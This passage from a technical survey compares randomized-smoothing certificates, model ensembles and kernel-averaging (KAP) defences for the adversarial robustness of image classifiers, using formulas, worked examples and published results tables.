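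Averaging nine unrelated kernels would lower the ratio of signal to worst shift, because it reduces the shift to a third but each kernel's signal to a ninth.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can give a provable defence when the classifier uses it at test time. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing as such a defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight version of its guarantee. The method takes any classifier $f$, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

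$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+n)=c\right), \qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $c$ stands for a class. Suppose $f$ picks the most common class with probability at least $p_A$ and every other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and $R$ is the certified radius. If one knows only that the other classes share the remaining probability, the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a class that wins 90% of the votes has a radius of 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 1.16.

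The proof for two classes looks for the least robust classifier that fits the known value of $p_A$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise cloud from $x$ to $x+\delta$, and the question is how many votes this can cost the winning class. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier, the winning class keeps a share of

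$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof uses no property of $f$ apart from the vote shares, so $f$ can be any network, including a random one. It can't give a larger radius without more information about $f$, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond $R$.

A linear two-class classifier gains nothing from smoothing. The noise is symmetric, so the vote agrees with the classifier, and the certified radius is the distance from $x$ to the boundary. For a detector $\bar w$ with its boundary at zero, this distance is $\bar w\cdot x/\|\bar w\|$. For an edge of strength 1, it equals the ratio of signal to worst shift worked out above, so averaging nine kernels with $c = 0.5$ raises the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.87, entirely by changing the weights.

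The main drawback is the amount of computation. No one can calculate the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for $p_A$, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that was too large. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

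The network also has to classify noisy images well, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. One of their ImageNet classifiers reached 49% at a radius of 0.5, and another reached 12% at 3.0. With no required radius, the first was 67% accurate and the second 44%, because certifying the larger radius needs more noise.

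### Averaging whole networks under noise

Random errors matter directly in this setting, because a network that changes its answer from one noisy copy to the next has a low $p_A$. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2021) averages the class scores of several separately trained networks and uses the result as the classifier $f$. The networks have the same architecture and training method and differ only in their random seed.

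Their analysis concerns the margin, the score of the winning class minus that of a rival. They split each network's scores into a part that depends on the random seed and a part that depends on the noise in the image. Averaging leaves the expected margin the same. For $k$ networks, it multiplies the variance of each part by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between networks for that part. This is the earlier formula, $\rho+(1-\rho)/K$, in a different form, and it levels off at $\zeta$. If $m_i$ is the expected margin over rival $i$ and $s_i^2$ is its variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes:

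$$p_A \ge 1-\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{m_i^2}$$

This holds only if all the expected margins are positive. When the networks tend towards a wrong class, averaging makes them more consistently wrong.

With two classes and normally distributed margins, the certified radius is $\sigma m/s$. Averaging nine networks whose margins have a correlation of 0.5 would therefore increase the radius by 34%. With a correlation of 0.9, the increase would be 5%.

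Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives their results for 110-layer networks with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Misclassified images count as zero in the average certified radius.

| Training | Networks | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 0.535 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% |
| Noise only | 10 | 0.648 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
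| Noise and a consistency term | 1 | 0.708 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% |
| Noise and a consistency term | 10 | 0.756 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| Noise and adversarial training | 1 | 0.707 | 46.0% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| Noise and adversarial training | 10 | 0.730 | 45.8% | 38.8% | 25.0% |

Averaging ten networks trained only with noise increases the average radius by 21% over a single network. The gain falls to 7% when training includes a loss term that rewards consistent answers under noise, and to 3% with adversarial training. Better training leaves less variance for averaging to remove, and a single network trained with the consistency term outperforms ten trained without it.

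The benefit also levels off early, as the formula predicts. With noise of 0.25, a 20-layer network trained only with noise has an average certified radius of 0.434. Averaging five such networks raises the radius to 0.500, and averaging fifty raises it to 0.517.

Drawing more noise samples is no substitute for averaging networks. For one example image, averaging fifty networks instead of using one raised the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing fifty times as many samples for a single network raised it by 28%. Extra samples make the estimate of $p_A$ more precise, but averaging networks can increase $p_A$ itself.

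The column for a radius of 1.75 can be roughly compared with the usual L-infinity benchmark. Perturbations within the L-infinity budget of 8/255 have an L2 length of at most 1.74, so an image certified at 1.75 is safe from all of them. The best ensemble in the table certifies 25% of the images. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, but without a proof that no better attack exists. Certificates designed for L2 are inefficient against L-infinity perturbations, and part of the gap comes from the proof method. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrows the difference between certified and measured robustness by using a radius that accounts for how fast the classifier's output can change.

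*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) studies certified ensembles that combine their members by majority vote. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) trained five networks with varying noise, using the softened outputs of teacher networks as labels, and then combined the five networks' probabilities. They could use Cohen's formula unchanged because it holds for any classifier, including an ensemble.

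On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 1.0 and a noise level of 1.0, *CEAR* by Sadig and colleagues reports a certified accuracy of 20% for the best version of its method, 16% for an older weighted ensemble and 11% for a single network. But at the same radius and noise level, Horváth and colleagues measured 22.0% for a single 110-layer network trained only with noise, and 24.8% for an ensemble of ten. The low single-network baseline in *CEAR* makes its improvement look larger than it is, and its experiments do not include Horváth's method.

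### Does a stack of KAP blocks repeat the smoothing?

Bashivan and colleagues link KAP to randomized smoothing. They view a stack of KAP blocks trained with noise as applying the smoothing recursively. A small perturbation can grow as it passes through a network, and smoothing at every layer might stop this early, but several steps of the proof for randomized smoothing do not apply to the stack.

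The most obvious gap is that Bashivan and colleagues switch the noise off at test time, whereas a certificate covers the vote over noisy copies. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, also says that the certified model is the smoothed classifier. The underlying network can be far less robust. Suppose it classifies every point around an image correctly except those in a thin sliver very close to the image, where the noise lands once in a thousand times. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the vote has a certified radius of 0.77, but without noise an attacker needs only a tiny step into the sliver.

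Averaging over kernels can't replace the missing noise. Randomized smoothing applies one function to many noisy versions of the input, whereas a KAP layer applies several kernels to one version. The differences between the kernels are fixed after training, so an attacker with access to the weights knows them. These differences also follow no particular distribution, while the proof behind randomized smoothing assumes Gaussian noise of a known size.

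The position of the average in the block is a further problem. KAP takes the mean directly after the convolution, where everything is still linear. Even if the noise were on, averaging a linear output over it would give

$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\bar w\cdot(x+n)\right]=\bar w\cdot x$$

This is the output without noise. Smoothing can change a function only where the function is nonlinear, and in a KAP block the nonlinearity comes after the averaging. Horváth and colleagues instead average the outputs of entire nonlinear networks and then take a vote over noisy images.

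A proof for each layer would also need limits on the layer's outputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) says the guarantee, in its general form, applies to expectations of bounded functions. The average of a function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise can't change faster than about $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The output of a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has no upper limit, so after smoothing it can still rise as steeply as the unit's weights allow.

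Bounded units would not be enough either, because the guarantees have to combine across layers. A certificate for layer 5 would cover small changes to that layer's input, but the earlier layers may already have turned a small change to the image into a large one. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the limit of $0.4/\sigma$ allows each layer to magnify a change by up to 1.6 times, so ten layers with one unit each could magnify it about 100 times. Layers with many units can magnify a change more, so the bound for a real network would be weaker.

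KAP and randomized smoothing both train with noise, which Cohen and colleagues use to prepare a network for the vote. A KAP network may therefore be a good starting point for a certified classifier. To get the certificate, one adds noise to many copies of the image, runs each through the whole network and counts the votes. The noise inside later blocks can be on or off, since the proof also allows random classifiers. The proof does not use averaging over kernels, though this averaging may raise $p_A$ and so increase the radius.

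Newer methods can avoid much of the sampling without giving up the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tens of thousands of noisy runs per image that certification typically needs with calculations on class probabilities. This reduces the computation needed for certification nearly tenfold. The method still accounts for how noise affects the classification, which a KAP network does not do when its noise is switched off.

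## Is one averaged network harder to attack than several models?

A KAP network has no certified guarantee of robustness, so the argument for choosing it over several separate models depends on Bashivan and colleagues' suspicion that separately trained networks share weak spots. They note that attackers have already defeated ensembles that average whole networks. They argue that if averaging made every kernel in a single network robust, a perturbation that fools the full network would be much harder to find.

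The argument is strongest for deep networks. KAP averages after every convolution, whereas a model ensemble averages only once, after the perturbation has passed through every layer of every member and may have grown. In the earlier example with nine kernels, averaging raised the ratio of signal to worst shift from 0.50 to 0.87, a factor of √3. If each of ten layers contributed that factor, the total gain would be 3⁵, or 243, compared with √3 for averaging nine whole networks under the same assumptions.

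These gains may not multiply. The factor of √3 requires the kernels' unwanted sensitivities to be unrelated, but KAP training makes neighbouring kernels alike. A network can also be fragile even if each of its kernels is robust. Suppose the last layer takes 512 features with weights of 0.1, and an attacker can change each feature by only 0.05. If all the changes favour the wrong class, its score rises by 512 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 2.6, which is often enough to change the label.

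The argument also leaves out an advantage of model ensembles. With eight models, a weakness in one affects only an eighth of the average, but in a single network, a perturbation that gets past one kernel group in an early layer can influence all later computation.

### Fewer adversarial examples, or a longer search

A defence can make a network harder to attack by leaving fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or by making them harder to find. Only the first gives lasting protection, because attacks improve and computation gets cheaper. Robust accuracy doesn't show which of the two a defence has achieved.

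A KAP network is easier to attack than several models, in that searching for a perturbation takes less computation. An attacker has to run all $K$ models forwards and backwards to get the gradient of their average, so each step takes $K$ passes. One pass through a KAP network covers all the kernel groups, and it takes no more computation than a pass through an ordinary network once the attacker has merged the averages into the weights. AutoAttack takes up to about 4,900 steps per image, which means up to about 39,200 passes against eight models and 4,900 against one KAP network the same size as one of them.

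An eightfold increase in computation is weak protection, however. The defender bears it for every image, and the attacker only for the images under attack. An attacker who sees only the class scores avoids it entirely, because one query returns the averaged scores however many models contributed to them. A better attack can also save far more than a factor of eight. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) presents an attack designed for ensembles. Against one ensemble of eight networks, it did better in 10 steps than PGD and AutoAttack's two versions of PGD did in 500.

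The difference in computation also disappears when the KAP network is as large as the whole ensemble. A convolutional layer's computation grows with the square of its width, so a KAP network about 2.8 times as wide as each model in an ensemble of eight needs roughly as much computation per pass as all eight. The comparison therefore depends on whether averaging kernels removes more adversarial examples than averaging models does.

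### How weaknesses transfer

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive an exact rule for how perturbations transfer between linear models. If an attacker aims a perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ at a model with weights $\hat w$, another model with weights $w$ loses

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|\cos(w,\hat w)$$

from its margin. Models with weights at right angles to $\hat w$ lose nothing, and models with parallel weights lose as much as the target.

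A perturbation aimed at one kernel in a KAP layer changes the outputs of neighbouring kernels almost as much, because they are similar. Separately trained networks share no gradient terms and start from unrelated random weights, so their weaknesses should be less alike. But they learn from the same images and may rely on the same fragile patterns.

An attacker can fool several models at once even if they have no weakness in common. Suppose one model relies on a faint texture in the sky and another on a faint texture in the grass. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker can exploit both textures at full strength at once. Under an L2 budget, a stronger change to one texture leaves less for the other, so averaging the models gives some protection. Bashivan and colleagues tested KAP mostly with L2 perturbations, whereas the ensemble studies below use L-infinity.

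Making classifiers robust may even give them more weaknesses in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the image regions that different classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was near zero unless both classifiers were adversarially trained, in which case it was consistently positive, even across architectures. Perturbations also transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers. This supports the suspicion that the models in an ensemble share weak spots, at least when they are robust. But if robust training leaves whole classifiers with similar weaknesses, it could do the same to the kernels in one network.

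The evidence that low transfer helps is better when the attacker targets a single member. Hsu and colleagues attacked the most accurate of many decision trees and tested the resulting examples on other trees with nearly equal accuracy. Trees that disagreed more with the target on ordinary data resisted the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets. Sadig and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often among networks with low transfer. But an attacker who knows the whole ensemble will target all its members at once, and such attacks have defeated most ensemble defences.

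### The ensemble of Pang and colleagues

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained several networks together so that a perturbation made for one would fail on the others. They rewarded the networks for dividing the probability not given to the right class differently among the wrong classes. Rewarding different answers would have lowered accuracy, since all the networks should choose the right class. On a picture of a horse, one network might rank deer second, another dog and a third truck. A perturbation that pushes the picture towards "deer" should then fool only the first.

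To measure this diversity, they take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, scale them to a vector of length 1, and put these vectors side by side in a matrix $\tilde M$. The diversity is

$$\det(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M)$$

which is the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. The training objective, called ADP, also rewards some uncertainty in the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that without this second reward, the best solution is for every member to give the right class a probability of 1. The diversity reward then has no effect.

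The ensemble seemed to work, with a reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 48.4% for L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.01, a little under a third of the usual budget of 8/255. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, were suspicious because at a budget of 0.02 it was reported to be more robust than an adversarially trained network. They also noticed that the original PGD test had used ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so the attack could reach the edge of the budget only if it never changed direction. They gradually strengthened the attack on the released networks.

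| Attack on the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong labels. Ordinary PGD with better settings had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. The diversity training had made adversarial examples somewhat harder to find, but they existed for every image tested.

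Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensembles in the same paper. One, by Verma and Swami, gives every class a binary code and trains each network to predict one digit of it. The code is meant to correct the errors if a few networks are fooled. Its reported accuracy was 57% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The evaluation also showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. A working attack could not leave accuracy that high, because a change of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. The cause was a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in the implementation. When Tramèr and colleagues removed it and used a stronger attack, accuracy at 0.031 fell below 5%.

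The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. An attack on this vote should aim to fool two of the three. Tramèr and colleagues first averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the result. This lowered accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not need a more complex attack.

These results agree with *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), which attacked several combinations of weak defences and found them not much stronger than their parts, even when the parts were meant to compensate for each other. The same pattern appears outside image classification. In the network intrusion tests of *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), ensembles averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on transferred attacks, lower than some of the individual models.

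### DVERGE and the MORA evaluation

Later ensemble methods were designed to reduce the members' shared weaknesses more directly. GAL, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, penalises similarity between the members' loss gradients, so that an attack step that raises one member's loss raises the others' less. TRS adds a penalty that makes the loss surface smoother.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, instead let the members learn from each other's weaknesses. Take a photograph of a ship and change it slightly until a hidden layer of network A responds as it would to a frog. The picture still looks like a ship, so the change has exploited features that only A relies on, or that A shares with other networks. Training then teaches network B to call the changed picture a ship. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the simplified loss for member $i$ as

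$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j\ne i}\ell\left(h^i(\tilde x_j),\,y_s\right)\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $h^i$ is member $i$, $\tilde x_j$ is the picture changed to mislead member $j$, and $y_s$ is the true label, here "ship".

MORA, the attack by Yu and colleagues, addresses two problems that these designs create for gradient attacks. Averaging probabilities makes the gradient tiny when members are very confident, and diversity training makes the members' gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel when added. MORA therefore gives more weight to members whose predictions are easy to change and none to members it has already fooled. In the basic version for averaged probabilities, a member that gives the right class 99% and its closest rival 1% has a weight of about 0.02. A member that gives them 50% and 40% has a weight of 0.44, so it influences the next step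 22 times as much.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of eight small networks (ResNet-20) that average their networks' probabilities. The initial estimates come from the defences' own papers or, for TRS, a reproduction.

| Ensemble | Clean accuracy | Initial estimate at 0.01 | AutoAttack at 0.01 | MORA at 0.01 | MORA at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (Pang and colleagues) | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
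| TRS | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 1.0% |
| GAL | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 16.9% |

DVERGE is the only ensemble with much robustness left at 0.02, a budget still well below the usual 0.031. It also becomes more robust with more members. At 0.01, its accuracy under MORA was 25.3% with three members, 39.5% with five and 55.6% with eight. This is the best evidence here that a model ensemble can have fewer adversarial examples, rather than just making them harder to find. But Yu and colleagues point out that DVERGE takes about five times as much compute to train as ADP, and that it trains on perturbed images, much as adversarial training does. Averaging may therefore account for only part of its robustness.

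The experiments also show that an attacker can defeat an ensemble by fooling a minority of its members. MORA could succeed by fooling three of eight members when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it averaged the raw class scores. Suppose six members score the right class 1 point above a wrong class, and the other two score that wrong class 4 points above the right one. The wrong class then has the higher average score, by a quarter of a point.

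A majority vote would classify that image correctly, but voting was less robust than the other two methods for most of the ensembles. For DVERGE with eight members, accuracy at 0.01 was 46.1% with voting, 55.6% with averaged probabilities and 60.5% with averaged scores. One likely reason is that a vote ignores confidence, so five members that are barely wrong outvote three that are clearly right.

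### Choosing a member at random

A randomized ensemble picks one of its members at random for each input instead of averaging them. This takes only as much computation as using one network, and the attacker can't know which member will classify the input. In experiments by Pinot and colleagues, randomized ensembles of two adversarially trained networks seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

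Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the gain came from a flaw in the test. The usual attack follows the gradient of the members' average loss. For linear classifiers, they proved that this amounts to attacking an auxiliary classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Suppose two members have decision boundaries at right angles, each at a distance of 0.9 from the image, and the L2 budget is 1. The averaged gradient points halfway between the boundaries, so the attack moves only 0.71 towards each and fools neither. An attack on one member alone would cross its boundary and succeed half the time.

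Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack, ARC, that avoids this mistake. If the members are linear classifiers and all are initially right, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them, if such a perturbation exists. In their main comparison, the randomized ensembles were less robust to ARC than a single adversarially trained network for all five architectures. KAP doesn't have this problem, because it makes no random choice at test time and its gradient comes from the classifier that gives the answer.

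### Theorems about independent failures

There are theorems that promise large gains from ensembles. Hsu and colleagues consider a majority vote among $k$ models, where $k$ is odd and a perturbation fools each model with probability at most $p$, which is below one half. If the models fail independently, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most

$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, each additional model multiplies this limit by 0.8. It is 13% for nine models and about 0.001% for 51.

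Correlation between the failures removes most of this benefit. If the correlation between any two models' failures is at most $\rho$, Hsu and colleagues prove a weaker limit, which for very large ensembles approaches

$$\frac{p(1-p)\rho}{p(1-p)\rho+\left(\frac12-p\right)^2}$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 47%, which is useless as a guarantee because a single model fails only 20% of the time. The limit falls below 20% only when the correlation $\rho$ is under about 0.14.

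A deeper problem is that the theorem describes how often a rule for perturbing images, fixed in advance, fools the majority, whereas an attacker looks at all the models and then chooses the perturbation that fools most of them. The models' failures on that perturbation wouldn't be independent, even if they were independent for every fixed perturbation.

If nine models each fail on a random 20% of perturbations, independently of the others, a given perturbation has a 2% chance of fooling at least five of them. An attacker who tries 200 unrelated perturbations then has a 98% chance of finding one that works. Fewer perturbations would fool a larger ensemble, but the attacker has $2^{3072}$ to choose from even if every value in a CIFAR-10 image must move up or down by the full budget, and gradients make the search much more efficient than random guessing.

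Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several models together, but argue that this takes a lot of computation and that a perturbation that fools many diverse models may not exist. The first argument is reasonable for the decision trees in their main experiments, where an attacker can't follow a gradient. With neural networks, an attacker can easily average the models' gradients, and this was enough to defeat EMPIR.

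The independence assumption fits kernel groups even less well than it fits separate models. Each group acts as a single kernel at test time, so there is no majority of unfooled kernels to outvote the fooled ones.

### Ensembles with adversarial training

Recent ensembles usually combine diversity with adversarial training. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train three networks together, and each network concentrates on images where the other two disagree. When training network A, they multiply part of the loss by $e^{\mu|h_b-h_c|}$, where $h_b$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that networks B and C give the right class. In their most robust version $\mu$ is 5, so a disagreement of 0.8 multiplies that part by 55 and a disagreement of 0.1 by only 1.6. They reason that A's prediction decides the ensemble's answer when B and C disagree.

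With three ResNet-20 networks and perturbations of up to 0.031, this method reached 51.75% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.74% on clean images. In the same comparison, DVERGE had 44.27% robust accuracy, ADP 36.05% and GAL 34.70%. Using four networks, or three of different depths, raised the new method's robust accuracy only to about 53%. Li and colleagues don't include a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 for comparison, so their results show which ensemble method is best but not how much an ensemble improves on a single network. Single networks have passed 70% on the same benchmark, though they are much larger and many were trained on far more images.

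Adding members can make an adversarially trained ensemble less robust. Yu and colleagues tested versions of DVERGE with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.03. Accuracy under their attack, MORA, was 42.7% with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%, so the larger ensembles may just have a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness. AutoAttack gave almost the same figures as MORA, which suggests that AutoAttack is a fair test of ensembles like those of Li and colleagues.

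### A comparison nobody has made

Bashivan and colleagues did not compare KAP with a model ensemble of equal size. Their tables contain only single networks: ResNet-18 with and without KAP, some trained with noise, and adversarially trained baselines. None of the ensemble evaluations by Tramèr, Yu, Dbouk, Li and their colleagues includes a KAP network either. Only the argument, therefore, supports the claim that averaging kernels gives more protection than averaging models.

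This question can't be answered by combining figures from different papers, because the attacks and networks differ. The KAP experiments on CIFAR-10 use L2 perturbations of up to 1.0, while the ensemble studies use L-infinity limits between 0.01 and 0.031. The networks also differ greatly in size. A ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million weights, so eight of them together have roughly a fifth as many weights as one ResNet-18.

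A fair test would give the single averaged network and the separate models the same total computation, training noise and perturbation budget. It would include an ordinary network of the same size, since extra width alone may improve robustness, and an ensemble whose members each use KAP. It would also use attacks suited to each design, with MORA or a similar attack for the separate models and both gradient attacks and Square for KAP, in case training with noise has made KAP's gradients misleading.

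## Theories of how features share units

Until someone runs such a test, theory about how hidden units represent features (the properties of an input that a network detects) is the best guide to what grouping should do. One line of work proves that training can blend several features into one unit, and that this makes a network fragile. Another studies layers that represent more features than they have units. Neither deals with kernel groups, so applying them to KAP takes some inference.

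### Several features in one unit

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse an artificial classification problem. An input is a list of $d$ numbers and comes from one of $k$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are at right angles to each other and have length $\sqrt d$. Some clusters form a positive class and a comparable number form a negative class. To draw an example, one picks a cluster $j$ at random and adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with variance 1 to every number:

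$$x=\mu_j+\xi$$

The positive class might be animals, with clusters for cats, dogs and frogs, and the negative class might be vehicles, with clusters for cars and ships. The training labels give the class but not the cluster.

The network has two layers and uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Half of its $2m$ hidden units count towards the positive class and half against it:

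$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{+,r}\cdot x+b_{+,r})-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{-,r}\cdot x+b_{-,r})$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights $w$ and the constants $b$, starting from very small random values. The theorem is that, with high probability, it gives all the positive units almost the same weights,

$$w_{+,r}\approx\lambda\sum_{j\in J_+}\frac{\mu_j}{d}$$

where $J_+$ is the set of positive clusters and $\lambda$ is a common scale. The negative units get the same kind of blend of negative clusters. No unit detects cats, and each positive unit detects an equal mixture of cats, dogs and frogs.

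This network classifies nearly all unperturbed inputs correctly, but an L2 perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ makes it misclassify nearly all of them. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

An example with ten clusters, five in each class, shows where the difference comes from. We measure lengths in units of $\sqrt d$, so that each centre has length 1, and ignore the noise. An input from cluster 1 scores 1 on its own centre and 0 on the other nine. The trained network compares the sum of the scores on the five positive-class centres, 1, with the sum on the five negative-class centres, 0. An attacker who lowers each positive-class score by 0.1 and raises each negative-class score by 0.1 makes both sums 0.5, which puts the input on the decision boundary. This perturbation has a length of only $0.1\times\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32.

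A robust network can have one unit per cluster, with each unit subtracting 0.5 from its cluster's score and applying ReLU before the network sums the outputs. After the same attack, the unit for cluster 1 outputs 0.4 and the others output 0, so the answer is still right. The attacker now has to lower cluster 1's score to 0.5 and raise the score of a cluster in the negative class to 0.5, which takes a perturbation of length 0.71. The perturbed input then lies halfway between two centres of different classes, where no classifier could do better than guess.

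The fragile network adds up the scores before the nonlinearity, whereas the robust one adds them up afterwards. A KAP block averages before the nonlinearity, so it does not offer the protection that comes from adding afterwards.

Averaging more copies of the trained network wouldn't help either, because they would all contain the same blend. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves a related result. When the data points are almost at right angles to each other, the same perturbation works against every two-layer network that training on a given dataset might converge to. In this setting, separately trained networks do share weak spots, as Bashivan and colleagues suspect, but the units inside each network share them too, so averaging within one network is no better than averaging across several.

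The proof for feature averaging requires the input dimension $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters, and no image dataset comes close to this. Li, Pan and colleagues still observed the effect at much smaller sizes, on artificial data with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 training examples. They also merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a ResNet-18. Each unit's weights were then about equally similar to the average features of all five classes in its group, whereas training with the original ten labels produced units that each matched mainly one class.

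### Finer labels and sharper units

Those ten labels are also the remedy that Li, Pan and colleagues propose. They prove that when a network is trained on cluster labels, gradient descent aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Adding up the probabilities of the positive clusters then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. Under PGD attacks with an L2 budget, ResNet-18 networks trained on ten labels kept more of their two-class accuracy than networks trained on two, both on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experiments don't include a gradient-free attack.

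Finer labels don't force a network to separate its features. Suppose each animal's unit has weights equal to that animal's centre plus the sum of all the animal centres. A cat then produces an output of $2d$ from the cat unit and $d$ from the dog unit, so the network labels cats correctly. But a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can still change its answer on the two-class task. Finer labels help because gradient descent happens to find a better solution than this one.

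Changing the nonlinearity can also prevent the blend. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured the feature-averaging result and suggested an alternative to ReLU that multiplies a unit's output by roughly $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. With $p=3$, a unit that blends five clusters keeps a fifth of its output for each of them, while a unit aligned with one cluster keeps nearly all of its output for that cluster. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that for $p>2$ and little noise, training without adversarial examples finds a network that withstands perturbations of almost 0.71, the maximum in the example above. In their simulation with 20 clusters, a ReLU network, a deeper ReLU network and a network with a different standard nonlinearity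 all stayed fragile.

### When averaging kernels blends features

Averaging two units that detect the same edge keeps the edge and weakens each unit's other responses. If the units detect different features, averaging them produces the kind of unit in the theorem. A kernel group acts as one kernel with the mean of its members' weights, so KAP creates such a unit whenever neighbouring kernels detect different features. Neighbouring kernels usually differ at least slightly, because the preferred angle changes gradually across the sheet.

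The earlier calculation of signal and worst shift can show when this does harm. There, each kernel gave weight $c$ to a useful pattern that the whole group shared. Now let each kernel have its own useful pattern, let any two of these patterns have similarity $s$, and suppose the image contains only the first. The ratio of signal to worst shift for the average of $K$ kernels becomes

$$\frac{c\,\bigl(1+(K-1)s\bigr)}{\sqrt{K\bigl(1+(K-1)s\,c^2\bigr)}}$$

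| Kernels averaged | Ratio for $c=0.5$ | Ratio for $c=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| One kernel | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Nine, $s=1$ | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Nine, $s=0.8$ | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nine, $s=0.5$ | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Nine, $s=0$ | 0.17 | 0.30 |

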